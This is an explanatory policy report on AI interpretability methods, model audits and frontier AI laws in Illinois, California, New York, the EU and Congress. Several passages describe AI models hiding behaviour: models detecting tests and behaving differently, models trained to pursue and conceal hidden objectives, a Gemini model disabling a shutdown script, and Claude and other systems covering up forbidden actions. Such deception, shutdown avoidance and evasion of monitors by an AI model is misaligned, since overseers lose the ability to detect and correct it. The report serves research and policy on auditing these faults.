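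Shen and colleagues report that Canada's rules for automated government decisions require federal agencies to publish a plain-language description of how a system's components work. New systems had to comply fully by October 2023 and existing ones by April 2024.

### Inspecting a frontier model before release

A law addressing safety advocates' concerns could require developers to examine a model's internal activity before release, looking for hidden aims or signs that the model recognises when it is being tested. Developers would give the full results to a regulator and publish a summary.

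A law could require either a result or a procedure. It could require a developer to show that its model has no hidden aims, which would be extremely hard to do with current methods. It could instead require the developer to run certain methods and report what it found. That is achievable, but a developer could comply with a superficial search. The report would at least have to state which version the developer examined, which methods it used and how much of the model's behaviour remained unexplained.

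A regulator would also need a way to decide whether the findings were right. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly correct but had used methods whose results could not be compared. Lan and colleagues say the field has no standard system for auditing its experiments. They recommend, among other checks, running the same method on a network with scrambled weights. If the method still finds a convincing mechanism there, its findings about the real model deserve little trust.

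Sengupta and colleagues, who work at the AI company Lexsi Labs, would require developers to design models to be interpretable. Developers would build models from separable parts, limit how many concepts each unit can represent, and keep permanent logs linking outputs to internal pathways. But the researchers concede that mechanistic methods do not scale to frontier models, and they warn of "explanation theater", in which a compelling but false account reassures an auditor. A law imposing this design today would probably force developers to withdraw their leading models.

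Some proposals would require less. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that it was too early to mandate inspections, because nobody could say clearly what the law should require. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. An auditor could check such a disclosure against the company's records. But a company that did almost no interpretability work could comply by saying so, and Anthropic, which invests heavily in this research, would benefit from the comparison.

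Governments can also pay for better interpretability methods. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a research programme for this under DARPA, the military's research agency. The programme could produce the tests that a future law would need, but it would not require developers to use them.

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose in *Position* that any company releasing a frontier model should also have to release a small "analog" of it within one to three months, so that outsiders have something to study. The company would train the analog on the same data and then teach it to imitate the larger model (distillation). The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters (learned numbers) as the original, and anyone could download its weights. Companies that failed to comply could face fines or a temporary ban on further releases.

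The proposal depends on whether lessons from a small model apply to a large one. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers took a 500-million-parameter model that misbehaved whenever it saw a secret trigger, and found a change to its internal activity that suppressed the behaviour. They then adapted the change for models three and six times as large, where the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 5%. This is encouraging, but a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. It might also have abilities that the analog lacks, such as recognising a test, and these abilities worry safety researchers most.

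The estimated cost of about $93,000 for an analog with 8 billion parameters also looks far too low. It is based on 5,700 processor-hours for the main training run, whereas Meta reported using about 1.46 million processor-hours to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. At the hourly price that Upadhyay and colleagues assume, Meta's training run would cost about $18 million. A company with its own hardware would pay less, and a leading developer could afford it, but the cost is not trivial if the analog must learn from all the same data.

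The proposal would help researchers develop better inspection methods, but it could not replace an inspection before release, because even a perfect analog would arrive after the public had begun using the original.

### Keeping written reasoning readable

A law could also protect models' written reasoning. Developers can make this text less useful without intending to. If they penalise a model during training for writing about cheating, it may learn to cheat without writing about it. If they reward short reasoning, the text may become a shorthand that people cannot follow. They could also design a model that carries its intermediate steps forward as numbers instead of words.

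*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) calls the readability of models' written reasoning a "fragile" opportunity. It asks developers to measure how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from this text, publish the results and take them into account when training and releasing models. A law could make these steps mandatory. It could also require developers to keep unedited transcripts for inspectors and notify a regulator before adopting a design that reasons without words. The public might see only a summary, since full transcripts can contain private data or dangerous instructions.

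A regulator could test compliance by giving a model tasks that reward cheating, then asking reviewers to identify the cheating from the model's written reasoning alone. If reviewers caught 90% of cases with one model but only 60% with its successor, the developer would have to explain the drop before releasing the successor.

The test has to measure how well misbehavior can be detected from a model's reasoning. If regulators judged models by how innocent their reasoning looked, developers would have an incentive to train them to write innocent-looking text. Inspectors would therefore need the training records as well as the transcripts, to see whether the developer had rewarded the model for sounding safe.

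## Can today's methods make advanced AI interpretable enough for a legal test?

Inspecting a frontier model's internals depends more on unfinished research than the other four duties that a legislature could impose. Researchers have four main ways to find out what a large network is doing. They can look for recognisable features in its activity, alter that activity to see what changes, translate it into ordinary sentences, or read the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. All four have helped explain puzzling behaviour in real models. For a legal test, a regulator would also need to know how often a method misses a fault and how often it reports one that isn't there.

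### How the methods work

For every token a model reads, each layer produces an activation, which is a list of thousands of numbers. A single number usually means little on its own, so researchers train a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a sum of reusable patterns:

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *x* is the activation, each *d* is a pattern, and each *z* is the strength of that pattern. Training rewards the autoencoder for copying *x* accurately and penalises it for using many patterns at once, so almost every *z* is zero for any one token. Researchers then collect the passages in which a pattern is strongest. If most of them are contracts and court judgments, they label the pattern "legal language". The label is a guess based on these examples, and the pattern may be inactive in some legal texts that nobody checked.

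A label also doesn't show whether the labeled activity causes the model's behavior. To test that, researchers change the activity and run the model again. In activation patching, they might take a dangerous request that the model refuses and a similar harmless one that it answers. They rerun the harmless request, but replace one component's activity with its activity from the dangerous request. If the model now refuses, that component probably contributes to refusals. In steering, they add or subtract a whole pattern of activity while the model runs.

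Anthropic used steering when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, written in 2025 by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The researchers at Anthropic suspected the model was recognising the tests. They subtracted a pattern associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. An auditor who counted only the original answers would have reported no misaligned behaviour.

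A newer method translates activity into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. One copy receives an activation, *h*, and writes a short description of it. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, producing *ĥ*. Training reduces the average gap between them:

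‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so there is no correct answer to check a description against. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* instead rates a description by how accurately the activation can be reconstructed from it. The finished systems recovered between 60% and 80% of the variation in the activations.

The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case the model replied in Russian, and descriptions of its activity had mentioned Russian long before the reply began. The researchers suspected bad training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers untranslated.

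Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. They gave Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description of Claude's activity mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activity. The planned rhyme changed about half the time, and some of the new endings were garbled.

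The descriptions also contain false statements about the text the model is reading, at what the researchers call a "substantial rate". When the model read a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a claim that recurred over several tokens was more likely to be true. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, which they could check by reading it. They can't check a claim that the model "believes" it is being tested in the same way.

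The researchers tried to get round this by varying how much the situation resembled a test. Descriptions mentioned testing more often during evaluations than in ordinary use, and generally less often after the researchers made the prompts more realistic. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed such signs, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its written answer. On a test of whether the model would use blackmail, however, the method found fewer signs than appeared in the written reasoning, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. Describing every token of a long transcript would cost too much.

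Reading a model's written reasoning is the easiest method, and sometimes it is enough. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. Its reasoning showed that it was confused by two instructions, one to finish a set of maths problems and the other to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated that the shutdown took priority, the model complied every time. But written reasoning is becoming less informative as newer models do more of their work without writing it down. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade.

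### Searching for a hidden objective

The experiments closest to a real audit give investigators a model with a secret and test whether they can find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude to exploit flaws in its reward model, the software that scores a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. These included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

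Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could examine the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model queries, did not. The result favours deep access, but four teams and one model are a small sample. The fourth team also lacked both the weights and the data, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

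Later work by Anthropic researchers suggests that the data mattered a great deal. They replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an investigation many times without remembering the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for the incriminating documents.

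Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with their translation method. Agents that could only talk to the model and read descriptions of its activity found the underlying objective without seeing the invented documents. The researchers also left those documents out of the translation system's training data, but the system began as a copy of the model and so inherited some knowledge of them. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. If a developer loses or withholds its training data, an auditor could still learn something from the weights.

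The researchers had an advantage that a real auditor would lack. They trained the translation system on a layer where earlier work had found activity related to reward-model bias. A system trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never the objective behind them. The researchers also changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the old scheme undervalued. The change may be fair, but the team that invented the method also judged what counted as success. Agents that could search only the early training data often found the invented study almost immediately, without the translations.

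One model with one secret can't establish a general success rate. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flattered every user, some favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, and some gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

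| What the agent could use | Investigations that found the hidden behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries and transcripts of ready-made test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes many different openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
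| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to continue plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools all prompt the model rather than examine the network's internals. Prompting it in many different ways can bring out behaviour that an ordinary chat might not reveal. For example, the model that flattered Anthropic's staff, when asked to write the user's next message, wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on that clue.

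Tools that inspect internal activity helped with some models. In one group of models, the agent identified a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But with two of the tools that don't inspect internal activity, it succeeded in 15 of 16. Steering models towards honesty made results worse because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on them.

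Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents describing it were easier to catch than those that had learned it from example conversations. The hardest to catch were models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession. Across all the tools, the average success rate for that group was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour most resembles a fault that develops by accident in a frontier model, so a regulator could not take 58% as the detection rate for real audits.

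A more capable investigator would probably do better, because in many failed attempts the tools produced the right evidence but the agent misread or ignored it. For example, in a model that cheated on coding tests, one autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. However, a deliberately planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerged gradually, because brief extra training tends to leave clear traces in a small part of the network.

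### When simple baselines do as well

Sparse autoencoders have attracted much of the field's effort and produced some of its most discouraging results. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check which ones an autoencoder recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four designs they tested reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three found only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth found 43%. The autoencoders mostly found the most common features, which is worrying for a safety inspection because a dangerous aim might affect a model's activity only rarely.

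The researchers then ran a version of the control that Lan and colleagues recommend. They kept parts of the autoencoders at or near random values and trained the rest on activations from real language models. These handicapped versions scored almost as well as normal ones. They scored 0.87, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders, on how easily people or software could interpret the patterns. The scores were 0.69 against 0.72 on how well individual patterns matched known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making precise changes to a model's behaviour. Some of the handicapped versions could still learn a good deal, so the experiment casts more doubt on the scores than on the autoencoders. But a developer could not use those scores to prove to a regulator that it had found its model's real features.

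Other comparisons gave similar results. In AxBench, a benchmark cited by Orgad and colleagues, prompting and fine-tuning often controlled a language model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and expected detectors built from the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data. They mostly didn't, and the team gave the work a lower priority. It still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

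The same team has given up the near-complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal, and describes such goals as "far out of reach". Its leader, Neel Nanda, once hoped for much more, but now considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead", according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying he sees no realistic way to understand models well enough to give the "robust guarantees" that some people want.

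Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift from mainly trying to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts, towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team made the change partly because Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time. Anthropic already runs monitors that use translated activity, but the team says such tools are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

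Both teams have used interpretability to find faults that ordinary tests missed or couldn't explain, so their changes of plan don't mean that it has failed. But a law requiring developers to show that they fully understand their models would demand something that two of the best-equipped teams in the field no longer treat as their main goal.

### What a court or regulator could measure

A regulator can test an explanation of a model even if it is only partial. Google DeepMind's team recommends using an explanation to make a prediction that could prove wrong. Suppose a developer says it has found the mechanism that makes its model refuse dangerous requests. The regulator could write 500 new requests and ask one group of assessors to predict the model's responses using the developer's explanation. A second group would make the same predictions using only examples of the model's past behaviour.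 If the first group gets 80% right and the second 78%, the explanation has added very little, however convincing it sounds. The requests should include unusual ones, since an explanation can work well in ordinary cases and fail in the rare case that matters.

A regulator could test inspectors by giving them a set of models, some with planted hidden behaviours and some without, and counting how many they classify correctly. The models without hidden behaviours are essential for measuring how often inspectors report one that isn't there. AuditBench's success rates don't measure this, because every model in it had a hidden behaviour.

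False alarms matter more when real faults are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 models have a hidden aim, and an inspection method detects 58% of such aims but also flags 10% of sound models:

- Faulty models flagged: 5 × 0.58 ≈ 3
- Sound models flagged: 95 × 0.10 ≈ 10

About three-quarters of the alarms would be false, and two faulty models would pass. This might be acceptable if an alarm only led to further investigation, but the test would be a poor basis for banning a product or for trusting one that passed.

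The regulator would also need many trials. If inspectors found 18 of 20 planted faults, their measured success rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Even a precise figure would apply only to faults like the planted ones, so the regulator would have to plant faults in several ways.

Finally, a second team could repeat the inspection without seeing the first team's findings. Lan and colleagues explain why the two might disagree. In activation patching, the choice of prompts and how researchers measure the effect can change which components look important. Several circuits may also explain the same behaviour equally well, so two teams could draw different diagrams without either making a mistake. A regulator would do better to compare what the two explanations predict than to compare the diagrams.

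American federal judges already ask comparable questions about scientific evidence. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, they consider whether a method has been tested and peer reviewed, its known error rate, the standards for using it, and how widely experts accept it. An expert who testified that a model had a hidden aim, based only on its internal activity, would struggle to answer the questions about error rates and standards. The testimony would be much stronger if the activity had led to something a court could check directly, such as the faulty training data behind Claude's Russian answers.

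Interpretability researchers have not yet agreed on standards, and Orgad and colleagues say the field lacks clear signals of success. Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop guidelines gradually, in public, and warn against treating them as a checklist that proves a study correct. They point to biology, where researchers agreed on the minimum information that a report on one kind of genetic experiment must contain so that others can interpret and repeat the experiment. A regulator could require similar reporting from developers long before it could set a pass mark.

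### Should the law wait?

In a 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein described a way to slow AI development without campaigning for a pause. He thought it possible to win a political fight for a level of interpretability so high that it "renders the major systems null and void right now". He accepted that the standard might be impossible to meet, but thought voters would respond better to demanding that companies make a product good enough before selling it than to demanding that they stop.

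There is a good case for Klein's approach. Governments routinely make companies prove that a product is safe before selling it, and they don't usually drop the requirement because the proof is difficult. A company profits from releasing its model, so it seems reasonable for the company to bear the consequences if it can't explain how the model works. The rule would also give developers a strong commercial reason to pay for interpretability research. The idea had some political support. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, made explainability a main part of his 2023 plan for AI, although people had told him it might not be achievable.

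Somebody has to decide when a company has passed, which is difficult. If the standard were impossible to meet, the law would be a ban, and legislators ought to debate it as one. If it were vague, companies would press for a lenient reading and offer persuasive explanations that might not be accurate. In the same interview, Klein doubted that anyone understood the models well enough to audit them, and worried about "audit-washing", in which a completed audit reassures people without good reason. An interpretability test would depend on examiners with the same limited understanding.

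Amodei thought it was too early for a mandate. He preferred compulsory disclosure, partly because it would let developers learn from each other and let the public see which of them behaved more responsibly.

The history of sparse autoencoders is the best argument for Amodei's caution. A legislature that took expert advice in early 2024 might well have required developers to use them. By the end of 2025 Google DeepMind had shifted its effort to other work, and in the 2026 tests autoencoders added little to several audits. Companies would still have had to produce autoencoder reports, using researchers who could have been doing something better.

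But Amodei's argument is weaker now than it was in 2025. A law still can't sensibly require proof that a model has no hidden aims, but it could require a developer's inspectors to take part in a blind test with planted faults and publish how many they found, how many sound models they wrongly flagged, and what methods they used. Calling a requirement "too early" also sets no date for trying again, and the companies that would have to comply have an interest in waiting.

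A legislature could combine the two positions by imposing duties that become stricter as the methods improve. At first, developers would report how they had inspected each model and publish their inspectors' results in the blind test, with no pass mark. Once independent teams could reliably find several kinds of planted fault with few false alarms, developers would have to match that performance and investigate whatever they found. Later, the regulator could make a successful inspection a condition of release for the most dangerous models. It could act immediately in areas such as hiring, where, as Rudin argued, a readable model can often work equally well.

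Klein's supporters could fairly object that this plan lets companies keep selling models they don't understand, perhaps for many years, and that the stricter stages might never take effect. A fixed review date would help, particularly if the regulator had to publish its reasons for leaving the duties unchanged. The plan could also discourage developers from improving their methods, because doing so would bring stricter rules on them. Independent teams would therefore have to produce the evidence that triggers each stage, using models that anyone can study, such as those Sheshadri and colleagues have already released.

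## Which laws and bills require outside audits of AI developers?

Illinois has made outside audits compulsory through the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models, according to a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The audits start in 2028, so nobody yet knows how they will work in practice. No American state has adopted an interpretability test for advanced models.

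### What Illinois will require

The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that meet two conditions. The company must have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a general-purpose model, including any later fine-tuning and other material changes. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trained a huge model before it had many customers would therefore not have to be audited, nor would a rich company that trained an equally capable model with less computation than the threshold.

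Every large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
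- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight, or
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A biased hiring tool falls outside this definition, no matter how many applicants it unfairly rejects. Illinois has adopted the audit requirement that the safety community asked for, but it offers the ethics community very little.

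The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what protections it then applies, how it prevents the theft of unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of models that only its staff use.

The developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer and auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models.

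Auditors are entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published. The developer can limit note-taking, forbid copying and insist that auditors read sensitive material on its premises. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or tests of the model. An auditor could argue that "materials" includes the model's weights, but the developer might disagree, and the Act provides no way to settle the dispute except a lawsuit by the state's attorney general.

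The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material failures and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The report must describe how the auditor worked, what kinds of information it reviewed, who took part and any conflicts of interest they had. The lead auditor must sign it.

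Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It can remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

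DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, although the developer must keep a copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. Legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some of these reports, because the Act exempts unredacted copies held by the state from freedom-of-information requests.

### Does the audit test whether the safeguards work?

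The Illinois Act limits the audit to Section 10, which requires developers to follow a framework, publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid misleading statements. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in a different section. An auditor would check that the developer had a procedure for identifying incidents, because the framework must describe one, but would not necessarily check that the developer reported them on time. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the Act's obligations generally.

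The auditor will therefore mostly compare what a developer did with what it promised. If a developer's framework commits it to extra safeguards for any model that scores above 70% on a test of the ability to help create a pathogen, the auditor can confirm that the developer ran the test and applied the safeguards. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether 70% was too high, so a rival that set its limit at 90% could pass just as easily.

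*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, supports the law but calls this kind of audit "relatively modest" for the same reason. It also warns that some existing frameworks are too vague to audit, citing one developer's statement that "we may also solicit external expert input". A developer complies with that statement whether or not it consults anyone. Illinois can fine a developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a precise commitment creates a legal risk that a vague one avoids. The Act sets no minimum standard for any of the ten subjects.

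Some parts of Section 10 bring the auditor closer to judging whether a model is safe enough. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer told the public that a risk was low after its own tests suggested otherwise, an auditor would find the contradiction hard to ignore. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its safeguards for adequacy before a release, and an auditor can find out whether that review happened and who overruled whom. But an auditor has no grounds to find that a developer broke the law if it honestly followed a weak framework.

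### How California and New York lost their audits

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The California and New York laws require large developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires an audit. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that developers must disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

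In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 to check that they were complying with the bill's safety duties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected mainly to singling out models by their size and cost regardless of their use, not to the audits.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to suggest a different approach, and the legislature tried to carry out their recommendations in SB 53. In July 2025 the bill still required annual audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote in September. An analysis of SB 53 prepared for the California Legislature called the remaining bill an "extremely light-touch approach" that relied on transparency.

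New York also dropped an audit requirement. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the legislature first passed a RAISE Act with a requirement much like the one in Illinois, but it was removed during months of negotiation in which the industry had a strong influence. These cuts suggest that audits are among the first things legislators give up when they need a compromise.

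Illinois kept the audit requirement in its bill. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Senate passed the amended bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May 2026, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 six days later. The bill had sponsors from both parties.

### The industry's case against the audit

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. Three technology industry groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Levi and colleagues report that the Trump administration also strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers. The two developers' support is good evidence that the audit is practicable, but weaker evidence that it is demanding, since they can write the framework the auditor will use to judge them.

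The trade groups called the audit premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or settled safety standards. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) makes a similar complaint, that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". The Act's wording gives this complaint some support, because it requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and frontier AI has none of its own.

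The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers this argument weak. Developers and auditors have almost eighteen months from the law's signing until the audit requirement begins, and guaranteed demand should encourage firms to develop the necessary skills. Auditors also don't need an agreed measure of safety to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised.

Questions of judgement will be harder, because auditors might disagree about whether a developer who skipped two of twenty promised tests had "substantially complied". The Act does not empower any state body to settle this with binding audit standards. The NYU centre suggests that the emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance, which would help if auditors chose to follow it.

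Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. At $1 million, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' guess for a moderate audit, the fee would be only 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered:

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.002, or 0.2%

The developer would also have to pay lawyers and take engineers away from other work, but these costs are unlikely to threaten its business. Duplication is a stronger objection. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging "patchwork" of state laws, and if ten states each required a different audit, a lot of scarce expertise could be wasted. The Illinois Act partly addresses this by letting a developer comply through a federal standard that the state has recognised as equivalent, provided that standard also requires independent audits. It does not do the same for audits under another state's law.

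Developers also worry about confidentiality, because an auditor may see unreleased research or details of how to defeat a safeguard. The Act's limits on copying, rules on redaction and exemption from freedom-of-information requests address much of this concern. These protections may go too far, because Illinois has no procedure for an official to challenge redactions before an audit report is published, even if they are as heavy as Anthropic's cuts to METR's October 2026 report.

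Another risk for developers, according to the law firm Cooley, is that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators by exposing unresolved dangers and gaps between a company's policies and its practices, and could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. For the public, exposing such gaps is the purpose of an audit. But fear of lawsuits could lead staff to write down fewer of their doubts, leaving future auditors less to read. Cooley advises companies to review how legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential, would apply to an audit.

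### Europe relies mostly on self-assessment

The EU's AI Act covers many more uses of AI than the Illinois law, including hiring, but it usually lets vendors assess their own systems. Before selling a high-risk system, a vendor must complete a "conformity assessment", which checks the system against the Act's rules on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For hiring, education, credit scoring and most other uses the Act lists as high-risk, the vendor does this assessment itself. It reviews its quality controls and technical documents, signs a declaration that the system complies, and adds the CE mark. Regulators can investigate later, but no outsider has to approve the system before it goes on sale.

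Some systems need a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. A vendor of biometric software, such as facial recognition, must use one if the official technical standards don't exist or it hasn't fully applied them. Otherwise, it can assess itself. AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment those laws require, which for riskier products usually involves a notified body too.

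A notified body can get far more access than Illinois guarantees its auditors. It can examine the training and testing data, run its own tests if the vendor's are inadequate, and, once it has exhausted other reasonable means, ask for access to the trained model and its parameters. The European Commission can also extend compulsory outside assessment to other high-risk uses without a new law. These rules do not yet apply to high-risk systems because the July 2026 amendments postponed them too.

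Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, to train it. Developers of these models must evaluate them and reduce the risks, but the Act does not require them to hire an outside auditor.

Developers can show compliance with the EU AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, which include help with weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A signatory can skip the independent evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the code's risk assessment process, or if it searched early enough but found no suitable evaluator.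 A developer that does not sign the code must show compliance in some other way.

These evaluators examine the model itself, so they could find a dangerous ability that an Illinois auditor, working from company records, might miss. But the code doesn't include a yearly outside audit of whether the developer followed its framework. The two approaches would complement each other, and a large developer that sells in both places may be subject to both. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate a general-purpose model on its own initiative and appoint independent experts to help.

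These outside checks do little for the rejected job applicant. Illinois requires an independent auditor, but its law doesn't cover the hiring tool. The EU's rules will cover the tool but let the vendor do the checking. New York City's hiring law is an exception because it requires outside bias audits. Vietnam's AI law goes further on paper. Cooley reports that it requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes.

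### What Congress is considering

Congress has not passed an audit law, but two members have drafted two versions of one. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act for comment. The draft has no legal force.

The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have the federal government license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI developers, an idea also found in California's SB 813. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the IVO would check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. An IVO could therefore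 criticise a developer for setting its pathogen limit at 90%, which an Illinois auditor has no duty to do.

In return, the draft would override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how people use AI. The override and the federal duties on frameworks and audits would both expire after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If Congress did not pass a replacement, there would be no federal audit requirement, and states would have to revive their own laws or write new ones.

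Few people expected the draft to pass in that form. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported opposition from parts of the industry and from members of Congress. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies. In December, Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported that nobody had formally introduced the draft.

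Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July. The bill, H.R. 9925, takes up the parts of the draft about frontier models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it waiting in committee. If it does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

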